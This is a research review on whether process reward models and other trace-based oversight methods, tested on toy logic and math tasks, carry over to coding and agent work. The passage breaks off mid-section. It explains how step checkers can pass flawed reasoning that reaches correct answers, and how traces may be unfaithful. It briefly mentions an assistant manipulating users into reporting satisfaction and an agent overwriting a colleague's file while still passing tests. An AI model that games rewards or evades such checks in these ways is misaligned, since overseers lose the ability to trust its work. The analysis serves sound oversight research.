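# Do oversight methods proven on toy reasoning tasks work on open-ended agent work?

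## What do toy reasoning tasks give an overseer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. It gives overseers something to inspect besides the answer, and several oversight methods now depend on it. Some score each step of a solution. Others test whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer, search it for warning signs, or have a second model criticise it.

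Researchers first tested many of these methods on toy tasks: synthetic deductions, sums and puzzles whose steps a program can mark right or wrong. The work that now most needs oversight is done by agents, which are models that act over many turns, running code, searching or calling other tools. This work often has no answer key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how reasoning models learn, makes a similar distinction. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run code against tests. But a long agent task can end well in several ways, and which outcome is better may depend on context or later events.

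Whether an oversight method carries over to open-ended agent work depends on how much of its success on a toy task came from the task itself. A very small problem is enough to show what the task contributes.

### One deduction

In one toy task, the given statements are A, "A implies B", and "B implies C", and the goal is to derive C. B follows from A and "A implies B", and C then follows from B and "B implies C". Both steps use the logical rule called modus ponens.

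The dependency structure of this solution can be drawn as a diagram of five points, three for the givens and two for the conclusions. Arrows run to B from A and from "A implies B", and to C from B and from "B implies C". Anyone can follow the arrows backwards from a conclusion to find everything it depends on. Removing "A implies B" leaves both conclusions unsupported, while removing "B implies C" affects only C.

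This problem gives an overseer clear step boundaries and a list of premises for each step, with no extra work. A step ends where a new formula appears, so nobody has to decide whether a paragraph holds one inference or three. The list of premises lets a checker judge each step alone.

Given the premises, a checker can mechanically test whether they could all be true while the conclusion is false. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run this test with a logic solver in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, which uses the same small problem and includes a faulty solution to it. In that solution, the model concludes C from B and "A implies B". The step is wrong because both premises hold when A and B are true and C is false. C does follow from the original givens, though, so someone who looked only at the conclusion would have passed the step.

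Finally, toy reasoning tasks give an overseer a known set of valid routes, which the overseer needs to tell useful steps from merely valid ones. If modus ponens is the only permitted rule, the problem has exactly one route to C. If chaining implications is also permitted, there is a second route through "A implies C". If the problem also includes the irrelevant fact "B implies D", deriving D is valid but doesn't help prove C. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, call such a step misleading. They found that the models of the time were good at single valid steps but often chose the wrong one when several were available.

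### The families of toy task

Saparov and He built PrOntoQA, a set of questions about chains of categories. A typical question gives "Fae is a cat", "Cats are carnivores" and some irrelevant facts, then asks whether Fae is herbivorous. A program creates the categories first, then the proof, then the English, so each question has one proof and the researchers can parse a model's sentences back into logic. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses similar facts and rules but lists every possible proof of each answer. Some questions have more than 3,000 proofs, even at a depth of only five levels. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) introduces FLD, which consists of proof trees generated from the axioms of first-order logic and filled with random content, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help.

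*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the standard arithmetic dataset, which contains 8,500 grade-school word problems in ordinary English. A program can check the final number but cannot reliably check the steps, which makes GSM8K less of a toy than people tend to assume. A program can check the steps in iGSM, a synthetic counterpart from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), because the generator builds the dependency graph before it writes the problem.

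*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generates logic grid puzzles, in which one must work out from clues who lives in which house and drinks what. Its generator removes clues as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. Board puzzles such as sudoku are much the same for an overseer, because the rules determine whether the finished board is right and many sequences of moves can lead to it.

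| Task | Step boundaries | Premises of each step | Mechanical check | Known routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Yes | Yes | Every step | One proof |
| ProofWriter | Yes | Yes | Every step | All proofs |
| FLD | Yes | Yes | Every step | The generated proof |
| iGSM | Yes | Yes | Every step | Required quantities, in any workable order |
| GSM8K | Roughly, by line | No | Final answer | One reference solution |
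| Logic grids | No | No | Finished grid; single entries with a solver | No list |

### How step-by-step marking began

Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to score solutions. They generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier ranked highest, which is now called best-of-N. Later researchers used best-of-N to test verifiers, since a better verifier ranks a correct solution first more often. The test is indirect, because a verifier can pick the one correct solution out of a hundred without locating the errors in the other ninety-nine.

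A verifier can learn from an outcome reward, which scores only the final result, or from marks on the individual steps, which is called process supervision. A model trained to give such marks is a process reward model (PRM). In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two, using GSM8K. They had no program that could mark the steps, so they asked people to find the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model solutions.

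A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of problems wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a bad step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. For example, one solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number of face masks.

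Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on outcomes matched the human step marks 85% of the time but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a good step is easier to learn than computing the answer. They warned against expecting the same result outside mathematics. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. In other work, unwanted behaviour can improve the score, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

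In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, the harder MATH problem set and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. People marked each line positive, neutral or negative. The PRM's score for a whole solution was the product of its step probabilities, so three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give about 0.41. When choosing among up to 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat the outcome-trained scorer at every number of samples tested. The researchers attributed the difference from the 2022 result to scale. In their view, a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and the gap opens when step labels are plentiful. They said it was unknown how far these results extend beyond mathematics.

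### The rollout estimate

Eight hundred thousand human marks are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. To label a step $s_t$, let a model finish the solution N times from that point and count how often it arrives at the known answer $a^*$:

$$\hat{v}(s_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

Here $a_j$ is the answer that the j-th continuation reaches, and the indicator is 1 when that answer matches and 0 otherwise. In this soft version, a step scores 0.75 if six of eight continuations succeed. The hard version scores the step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both as common practice.

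The formula appeals to people who work on agents because it needs only a place to cut the solution and an answer to compare with, not premises, a list of routes or human marks. But *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that a rollout predicts whether the solution will end well, while a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is right. A wrong step may score well because the model notices and corrects it later, and a correct step may score badly because the rest of the problem is too hard.

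Hard labels are the most affected when continuations recover from a wrong step, because one recovery is enough to pass the step. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering, a wrong step passes 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang and colleagues checked their hard labels against 160 GSM8K steps they had marked by hand. The labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate as the number grew, which they attributed to false positives. PRMs trained on hard labels from eight continuations still picked better solutions than outcome-trained scorers did. Developers are still looking for cleaner sources of labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary prose.

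### A correct step and a used step

The checks described so far test whether each step is correct, but not whether the model used it to reach the answer. Given A, B and C, a model might recognise the pattern, settle on C at once, and then write two correct steps that played no part in its choice. Those steps would pass every check above. The checks therefore don't measure faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace describes the computation that produced the answer.

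Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, show how often a model can give a correct answer with an invalid trace, leaving aside whether the trace is faithful. They trained a very small model (124 million parameters) only on valid traces, using iGSM problems of up to 15 operations. A program then checked whether each new trace defined every name before using it, used exactly the inputs the dependency graph prescribes, got the arithmetic right and ended at the queried quantity. Among correct answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, compared with 31.6% at 23 operations, well beyond the training range.

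The kind of fault matters more here than the percentage, which comes from one training run of a tiny model. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 384 had no error of form or arithmetic, and the program caught them only by comparing them with the problem's dependency graph. At 20 operations, the same was true of 200 of the 256 invalid traces. These counts are about as direct a measurement as exists of how much the dependency graph helps in checking a trace. In one example, a marsh holds 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a trace can add the wrong quantity and still get the right sum. An overseer with only the trace and a calculator would not find the error.

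In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the opening of every training trace, about a fifth of its tokens. The model trained on these traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 60.1% of the 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. Text can evidently help a model compute even when nobody could follow it as a derivation. The researchers note that they did not measure faithfulness. A dependency graph alone could not measure it, because the graph records what a correct solution needs and contains no information about what happened inside the model.

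Researchers test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by intervening, for instance by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the trace mentions it. Another approach is to build the system so that the trace has to be faithful. Tafjord and colleagues had their model produce one inference at a time and added each conclusion to the stated facts before asking for the next. They describe the assembled proof as a record of the model's actual decisions. That is a fair description of their system, but the guarantee comes from the program around the model, which an ordinary free-running trace doesn't have.

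Monitorability is a weaker requirement. It is how well a reader can tell from a model's output, especially its trace, whether the model's behaviour has a specified property, such as cheating on a test. Even if the trace is full of bad arithmetic, a reader may still be able to tell from it that the model is cheating.

Researchers often score detectors of faulty reasoning steps by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random faulty step a higher suspicion score than a random sound one. Four faulty steps and five sound ones make twenty pairs, so if the faulty step scores higher in seventeen of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare faults are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when only one step in a thousand is faulty.

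### Three things people mean by "it transfers"

A claim that an oversight method transfers may be about a trained checker, a recipe or a finding. Evidence that one of these transfers is often poor evidence that another does.

Reuse means applying a trained checker, unchanged, to a new domain. Lightman and colleagues did this on a small scale when they gave their mathematics process reward model recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics. From 100 sampled answers per question, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. This counts as reuse, but the new questions were similar to the original ones in that each still had an answer key.

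Rebuilding a checker means keeping the training method and replacing the labels. *Math-Shepherd* rebuilt the PRM using labels from rollouts instead of from humans. The agent versions are mostly rebuilds too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, so PRMs for agents have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. A rebuilt checker that works is evidence for the training method, but not that the original PRM could evaluate a trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and results.

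Repetition means that a finding recurs on different tasks, whatever tools the researchers use. For example, researchers had found in maze planning and question answering that right answers and valid traces do not always occur together, and Puduppully and colleagues later found the same in arithmetic. The 2022 finding that process and outcome supervision give similar final answers on grade-school math problems did not hold on MATH, even though both sets of problems are mathematical.

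## Do step checkers trained on logic and mathematics work on ordinary text and code?

Reusing a trained checker is the simplest kind of transfer to test. Researchers have tried checkers trained on formal logic on ordinary prose, and checkers trained on mathematics on code, and they usually help. How much they seem to help depends on whether the researchers scored the checker's marks on individual steps or only the answers it picked. The evidence for prose includes both measures, while nearly all the evidence for code is about the answers.

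### Training on symbols, testing on prose

Kamoi and colleagues use the faulty two-step deduction described earlier to explain FoVer, their method for making PRM training data. A language model first writes a step-by-step solution in formal notation, and tries again if the notation is invalid. A formal tool then marks each step right or wrong. The researchers train a language model on the marked steps to output "correct" or "incorrect" for each step. The method doesn't need human labels or rollouts.

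Half of the 40,000 training steps come from logical deductions in a more varied successor to the FLD proofs. Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, labels these steps as correct or incorrect. The other half come from grade-school word problems. The problem's conditions become premises and a candidate answer becomes the claim. A model then writes a proof of the claim, and the proof assistant Isabelle checks it. Half of the steps from each source are wrong.

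To mark a step with Z3, one adds the opposite of its conclusion to its premises and asks whether everything can be true at once. If it can't, the premises force the conclusion and the step is valid. In the example, the model's first step derives B from A and "A implies B". Since "A implies B" means the same as "not A, or B", the formula is

$$(\neg A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B$$

A has to be true, so the bracket requires B, but the last term rules B out. No assignment works, and the step passes. The second step derives C from B and, mistakenly, "A implies B" again:

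$$B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C$$

Making B true and C false satisfies this formula whatever A is, so the step fails.

Kamoi and colleagues tested PRMs on prose, which their FoVer training had not included. They used ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in ordinary language in which people marked the first wrong step, and compared each PRM with the same language model before the extra training. Average AUROC, on a scale where 50 is guessing, rose from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B, both small open models. Both improved on all four sources of problems, from grade school to olympiad level. Because the test measures how well the PRMs judge individual steps, it is direct evidence that their step checking carried over to mathematical solutions in prose.

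The gains were much smaller in best-of-7, where the trained PRM chose among seven solutions. Llama's average rose from 48.9% to 50.6% on logic and from 53.0% to 54.7% on mathematics. Qwen's rose from 54.2% to 56.6% on logic and from 64.8% to 66.2% on mathematics. Only the two mathematics gains were statistically significant, and on the MATH problems the Llama PRM did slightly worse than the untrained model.

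### Why ten points became two

In best-of-7, the checker's choice affects accuracy only when some of the seven solutions are right and others are wrong. Suppose the generator solves 50 of 100 problems in all seven attempts and fails 30 in all seven. The checker's choice then matters only for the remaining 20. If a better checker picks a right solution for 14 of those instead of 12, its success rate on them rises from 60% to 70%, but overall accuracy rises only from 62% to 64%.

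AUROC also compares steps from different problems, so a checker can score higher by recognising which problems tend to go wrong. That doesn't help it choose among seven solutions to the same problem.

The scoring rule also matters, because Kamoi and colleagues score a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one low score can drag down a good solution. In one of their examples, a solution to an inequality rounds 5.444… to 5.44, which is harmless because the problem asks for a whole number. The untrained Llama model gave the step a score of 1.00, and the trained PRM gave it 0.68, presumably because formal proofs don't allow rounding. The whole solution then can't score above 0.68, though a few such scores would hardly change an AUROC calculated over thousands of steps.

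In this example, the checker carried over from the toy task an ability to find logical faults. On a scheduling question, it cut the score of a bad inference from 0.94 to 0.06. But it also carried over a standard of strictness that ordinary writing doesn't follow.

### Further from the training tasks

Llama's gains were larger on two sets of tasks that are less like logic and mathematics. Its best-of-7 accuracy rose by 7.8 points on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and by 6.0 points on a group of tasks that involve reading schedules, tracking swapped objects and sorting words. Qwen's accuracy did not change on natural language inference and rose by 1.0 point on the other group. On a general-knowledge exam without mathematics, Llama lost 2.0 points and Qwen gained 2.4.

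The result depends a good deal on the starting model. With the newer Qwen 3 4B, Kamoi and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.7 points over five benchmarks. A plausible explanation is that part of the training teaches a weak model how to mark steps, which a stronger model can already do. If so, the gains from this kind of transfer will shrink as models improve, and that won't mean the training has failed.

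The same experiments also tested PRMs from other developers, with less encouraging results for training on mathematics. Three Qwen-based PRMs, one of them trained on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues, all did worse than the untrained Qwen model on both the inference tasks and the scheduling group. The human-labelled one scored 56.4% on inference, against 58.4% for the untrained model, and 67.1% on scheduling, against 69.7%. These are small differences on a few hundred questions per task. Two Llama-based PRMs trained on rollout labels did improve on inference, and one of them also improved on the scheduling group. Still, the Qwen results are a reason not to assume that a good mathematics checker is at least harmless on other tasks.

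### Labelling the prose itself

FoVer relies on transfer from symbols to prose. *LeanPRM*, from October 2026, avoids this by attaching formal labels to prose proofs. Anthropic's Claude models wrote each proof in one go, pairing every sentence with a line of Lean code. They received no feedback from Lean, so the mistakes in the data are ones they made while attempting correct proofs. When a line fails, its sentence and every later sentence count as wrong. A second model call uses the error message to classify the fault as mathematical or only in the code. The dataset contains 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

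The researchers trained the same four-billion-parameter model twice, with the same recipe and number of updates, once on the Lean labels and once on the human labels of Lightman and colleagues. They then measured the share of 200 held-out proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly. That share was 48.2% before training, 60.3% after training on the human labels and 74.7% after training on the Lean labels.

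Those 200 proofs came from the same pipeline as the training data, so the outside benchmarks deserve more weight. The Lean-trained verifier scored higher on three of the four, including Hard2Verify, a set of difficult open-ended proofs (72.8 against 63.1), and a set of graded olympiad proofs (66.4 against 57.0). It scored lower on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0), where it was barely better than the untrained model.

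That loss is informative because FoVer's gains were largest on ProcessBench. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those that Lightman and colleagues had people label. It also uses a more lenient standard than *LeanPRM*. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, whereas in *LeanPRM* an unjustified leap can fail even when its claim is true. A checker trained to one standard will look worse when graded by the other.

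Researchers also disagree about how to label a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. FoVer tests each inference separately, so it can mark such a step correct, while *LeanPRM* marks it wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls the question of whether the step is wrong ill-defined. It instead labels the whole solution up to a given point, so once an error appears, every longer portion is also wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the position of the first error. The choice hardly matters in a five-line proof, but it matters more when a solver can notice a mistake and go back.

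The *LeanPRM* labels are also noisier than one might expect from a formal proof checker. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5, read 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Much of the disagreement came from proofs with sound mathematics but faulty Lean code. The researchers removed the types of failure most prone to this, but in each of the two largest types they kept, the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. The judge is also a model and may be wrong, but the pattern makes sense because Lean is reliable when it accepts a formal proof, but may reject sound mathematics that was badly translated into Lean.

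Best-of-N again produced a smaller gain than step marking. Given 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the Lean-trained verifier chose a correct proof 35.9% of the time and the verifier trained on human labels did so 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The human-label verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, though human graders had judged only 30% correct, so its choices were close to random.

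*LeanPRM* is a rebuild that also reproduces FoVer's finding that a formal tool can be used to train a checker for informal reasoning. The training and tests cover only mathematics.

The researchers also trained the same model to solve problems instead of checking proofs. It improved from 30.0% to 47.5% at solving but not at all at checking, so for a model of this size, getting better at solving doesn't by itself improve checking. They also gave the checking task to general-purpose models with no special training, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 on Hard2Verify, compared with 72.8 for the trained verifier. A specialised step checker therefore has to beat a strong general model with a good prompt, a comparison that most transfer studies leave out.

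### A checker with no training

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a program to check steps, but does so while the model is still working on a logic grid. The model makes one claim per turn, such as "Bob's house is blue". The program keeps a list of the values still possible for each person and attribute. When it accepts the claim, it removes "blue" from everyone else's list, and if someone then has only one possible colour, it fills in that colour too. If a list becomes empty, the program reports a contradiction and the model has to revise its claim. In a second version, the program also gives a hint after each accepted claim, naming the unsolved attribute with the fewest remaining options.

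On 35 puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark, Claude Haiku solved none by itself, 28 with the checker, and 34 with the checker and hints. The zero looks suspicious because nine of the puzzles had only two houses and three attributes, and because Usmanova and colleagues trace Claude Sonnet's zeros on another set to a parser that misread its answers.

The SymStep ablation is more useful. On six puzzles, each run three times, the model reached 72% accuracy with contradiction reports alone and 100% with hints alone. It never contradicted itself when it had hints, and most of its failures without them came from looping, which an error detector doesn't help with. The hints can also come very close to giving the answer, as in the paper's sample transcript, where two of the four hints list a single remaining option. SymStep is good evidence that a model does better when a program keeps track of the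 puzzle for it, but rather weak evidence for step checking.

SymStep's check is also weaker than FoVer's. FoVer uses Z3 to test whether a conclusion follows from the premises, whereas SymStep tests only whether a claim contradicts what the program has already accepted, so a made-up fact passes if it contradicts none of that.

Usmanova and colleagues had to adapt SymStep's checking program to each domain when they moved from grids to arithmetic and finance. Using it in a new domain therefore means rebuilding the checker, and somebody has to write down what a consistent state looks like. The checker also doesn't always improve accuracy. On 35 algebra questions, Haiku got 89% right with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 66% with the checker. Adding hints brought it back to 89%.

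### From mathematics to code

Code is a natural next step for these methods because programs have a strict syntax and tests can show whether they work. But the reasoning that leads to a program is written in ordinary prose and includes design choices with no single right answer.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. A separate model, the generator, wrote eight programs for each task, and each PRM picked one. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the chosen programs solved, for each of two generators.

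| Generator | Benchmark | One sample | Majority vote | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HumanEval+ | 81.1 | 81.5 | 86.0 | 84.2 |
| 7B | MBPP+ | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
| 7B | LiveCodeBench | 14.2 | 15.6 | 22.6 | 18.7 |
| 7B | BigCodeBench | 49.0 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| 32B | HumanEval+ | 82.9 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| 32B | MBPP+ | 77.0 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 78.4 |
| 32B | LiveCodeBench | 25.8 | 28.2 | 30.3 | 29.7 |
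| 32B | BigCodeBench | 57.5 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 60.1 |

The mathematics PRM, reused on code, matched or beat the PRM rebuilt for code on seven of the eight rows. The largest difference was on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, where the mathematics PRM raised the smaller generator's score from 14.2% to 22.6%, while the code PRM raised it to 18.7%. Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise from mathematics to code.

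The experiment doesn't establish that the mathematics PRM learned what sound reasoning looks like and recognised it in a new setting, because the comparison has no 72B model without PRM training. A model ten times the size of the generator may be able to spot a working program without that training. FoVer's results include an untrained baseline, which accounts for most of the accuracy there.

The two PRMs differ in how their training data was labeled as well as in subject. The mathematics labels came from existing human-marked and rollout-marked data, and the researchers kept only steps where several models agreed on where the error was. A language model annotated the code data. The code PRM may have done worse because its labels were worse, in which case the result is weak evidence about how similar mathematics and code are.

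The advantage also shrinks with better generators. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics PRM beat a majority vote by 7.0 points with the 7B generator and by 2.1 points with the 32B one. The margin was 1.8 points with QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, though the researchers sampled four programs per task instead of eight. On BigCodeBench, neither PRM improved on a single QwQ sample.

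Chen and colleagues also compared the responses that PRMs choose, using a similarity measure based on the model's gradients. Chosen mathematics and code responses resembled each other more than unselected ones did (30.95 compared with 26.75). Responses in which the model rethinks its approach received higher scores. These results are equally consistent with the PRM recognising good reasoning in both subjects and with it favouring a writing style that often accompanies correct answers and that a model could learn to imitate.

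There is also some evidence of transfer in the other direction, from code to mathematics. *ReCode* (2025) uses a reward model for reasoning about code, unchanged, to train a mathematics model. The trained model did 7.4% better, in relative terms, than one trained without rewards for its reasoning. This too is a case of reuse, and performance is again measured by final answers.

Step checkers seem to lose accuracy when they are retrained for code. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) describes a PRM based on a model's internal attention patterns instead of its text. It ranked pairs of responses correctly 91.9% of the time in mathematics, but only 75.6% of the time in code after the researchers retrained it on 3,000 coding problems. Guessing would give 50%. Using the PRM as a training reward still raised average accuracy by similar amounts, 1.3 points in mathematics and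 1.6 in code.

Rebuilding a step checker for a new task can also fail, even when both tasks are toy tasks. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports many attempts to add step rewards when training models on linear algebra and logical inference. The researchers split solutions into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. They scored the steps with a model judge, with rules that matched intermediate values and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods helped at any of three model sizes. Where a plausible signal existed, it differed substantially between the two subjects.

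### A verifier that can run code

A checker that can use tools may need to carry less knowledge from one domain to the next. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to check mathematical solutions over several turns. The verifier can work forwards from the problem to the answer, or backwards from the answer to check that it meets every condition. It can run Python up to three times before giving a verdict of true or false.

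The researchers then reused the verifier on LiveCodeBench, where it could execute code, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, where it could use a new tool, web search. It correctly judged 70.9% of sampled programs, compared with 57.1% for the original Qwen3-4B. On HotpotQA it scored 66%, compared with 40%.

These are large gains, and the test is more direct than best-of-N because it scores the verifier's own judgements. But the verifier judges whole solutions, and Zhang and colleagues don't test whether it found the faulty step, so it could correctly answer "false" for the wrong reason. The HotpotQA test also used only 150 questions, so the 66% has a standard error of about four points. An untrained 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 63%, which is too close to 66% to tell the two apart.

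The reported accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sampled solutions were correct, which isn't reported. If 60% of the programs were wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would score 60%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the tools. In mathematics, the researchers tested the trained verifier with and without Python. Given 128 candidate solutions per MATH problem, the original model picked a correct one 72.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the verifier without Python and 79.0% with it, so most of the improvement came from the checking procedure and its training. Tools could easily contribute more in code, where running a program comes much closer to settling whether it works.

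Zhang and colleagues' mathematics results also show that best-of-N selection can get worse with more candidates. One existing PRM, EurusPRM, picked a correct MATH solution 38.8% of the time from 32 candidates but only 33.8% from 128. A larger pool contains more right answers, but also more wrong ones that a flawed scorer rates highly. The code comparison used best-of-8, which is an easier test than these larger pools.

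### Do the scores follow the steps or the answer?

The comparison by Chen and colleagues does not rule out the possibility that a PRM learned mainly to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, rather than whether each step is valid. Such a PRM would do well at best-of-N in mathematics, and quite possibly in code.

In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write several solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A solver or a test run determined whether each final answer was right. Human raters, with help from arithmetic checkers and code execution, judged whether the steps were valid. The researchers then compared both judgements with the scores from two process reward models for mathematics.

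The scores followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. Flawed reasoning that reached the right answer scored about as well as good solutions, while sound reasoning that ended in a slip scored about as badly as solutions that were wrong throughout.

Wang and colleagues ran this experiment to motivate their own training method, and it covers only two small PRMs. It also mixes mathematics with code, so it can't show whether the problem is worse in code. But the result is harder to dismiss because one of the PRMs was trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. A PRM trained on rollout labels might be expected to judge steps by the final answer, but human labels are supposed to prevent that. A likely explanation is that bad steps in mathematics usually lead to bad answers, which is also how Uesato and colleagues explained the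 success of outcome rewards. A PRM can then predict most of its step labels by predicting whether the final answer is correct.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) includes case studies in which a process reward model (PRM) with only indirect supervision from final outcomes could give high scores after a fatal error in a solution. There are only two cases, chosen to show the advantages of a rival method, but one would expect this behaviour from a scorer that estimates success.

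A scorer can get a high step-level AUROC without being able to locate errors. Suppose there are ten correct solutions of five steps each, and ten wrong ones with two sound steps followed by an error. A scorer gives every step in the correct solutions the same high score and every step in the wrong ones the same low score, so it can't tell which step in a wrong solution is faulty. Each of the ten faulty steps still ranks as more suspicious than the 50 sound steps in correct solutions and ties with the 20 in wrong ones. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (50 + 10)/70, or about 0.86, which matches the best FoVer result.

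No real PRM has perfect knowledge of outcomes, so this doesn't show that FoVer's checkers work this way. There is also better evidence that some checkers locate errors in mathematics. *LeanPRM* reports ProcessBench results using a stricter score that requires finding the first wrong step, and the verifier trained on human labels reached 83.0. None of the code studies above includes an equivalent measurement.

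Some developers deliberately tie step rewards to the outcome. Posterior GRPO, a training method for code described by Yang and colleagues, rewards the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct. This avoids rewarding persuasive reasoning that leads to a broken program, but it also gives no credit for sound steps when the program narrowly fails.

All the programs in these studies are single attempts at a fixed task, and the questions have known answers. If a PRM mostly predicts whether a short program will pass its tests, that fault is tolerable because someone can run the tests. An agent working in a shared code repository can make more kinds of mistakes without lowering its final score. For example, it might overwrite a colleague's file while writing a program that passes every test, and a PRM that scores steps by the expected outcome would not mark that step down.

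## What goes missing when the task is an agent's work?

Step checkers for logic and mathematics rely on it being clear where a step begins, what it depends on and what would make it wrong. In agent work, all of this is often unclear. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) write in *AgentPRM* that an agent's steps are hard to score because actions have no clear-cut correctness and decisions depend on one another. Earlier process reward models, by their account, treated each step independently.

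### A bug fix in five steps

The following trajectory is invented. A user complains that a monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month, and asks an agent to fix it.

1. The agent reads `report.py`, which selects orders whose time is earlier than a variable called `end`.
2. It guesses that the comparison is too strict and should also accept times equal to `end`.
3. It changes `<` to `<=`.
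4. It runs the tests. One fails, because an order from 3 p.m. on 31 March is still missing. The output also gives the value of `end`, which is midnight at the start of 31 March.
5. It changes `<=` back to `<` and moves `end` one day later. When the user runs the tests, they all pass.

A first attempt at the dependency structure gives a straight chain from 1 to 5, which is just the order in which things happened. The guess depends on the file, the first edit on the guess, the test result on the edited file, and the second edit on the test result. In the deduction of C from A, following the arrows backwards from C led to everything C needs, but here following them backwards from a correct fix leads to a wrong guess.

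The same test would have failed with the same output on the untouched file, so the fix is justified without that guess, and an account of its justification should leave out the arrow from the first edit to the test result. The arrow may belong in an account of what caused the fix, since the agent might never have run the tests without an edit to try. The only way to find out is to rerun the agent many times without the edit, and even that would give only a probability.

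Other arrows have no visible starting point. The fix assumes that nothing else in the file uses `end` and that the order times are in the same time zone. The agent may have noticed this in the file, assumed it out of habit or never considered it, and the log would look the same in each case. Zhao (2026) points out in *GRADE*, a way of drawing agent runs as graphs, that a log records the order of steps but not which steps relied on which. Reliance has to be observed in the log, declared through extra logging, or inferred under some assumption. Even an observed link, such as two steps that touch the same file, shows only shared access.

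The table lists what the agent's task lacks, compared with a toy task, and which methods suffer.

| What agent work lacks | Toy-task assumption | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of acceptable next steps | Someone can list the valid routes | Marking steps against reference solutions |
| A tie between being correct and being useful | An error spoils everything after it | First-error labels |
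| Immediate evidence of a step's value | Earlier steps are enough to judge a new one | Scoring steps as they appear |
| Stated, lasting premises | The problem contains every fact a step needs | Solver checks |
| A settled goal | A known test separates success from failure | Outcome rewards, rollout estimates |
| A way to undo every action | Anyone can restart from any step | Rollout estimates |
| Natural step boundaries | Everyone divides the work in the same way | Step accuracy, scores that combine steps |

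### Many good moves and useful mistakes

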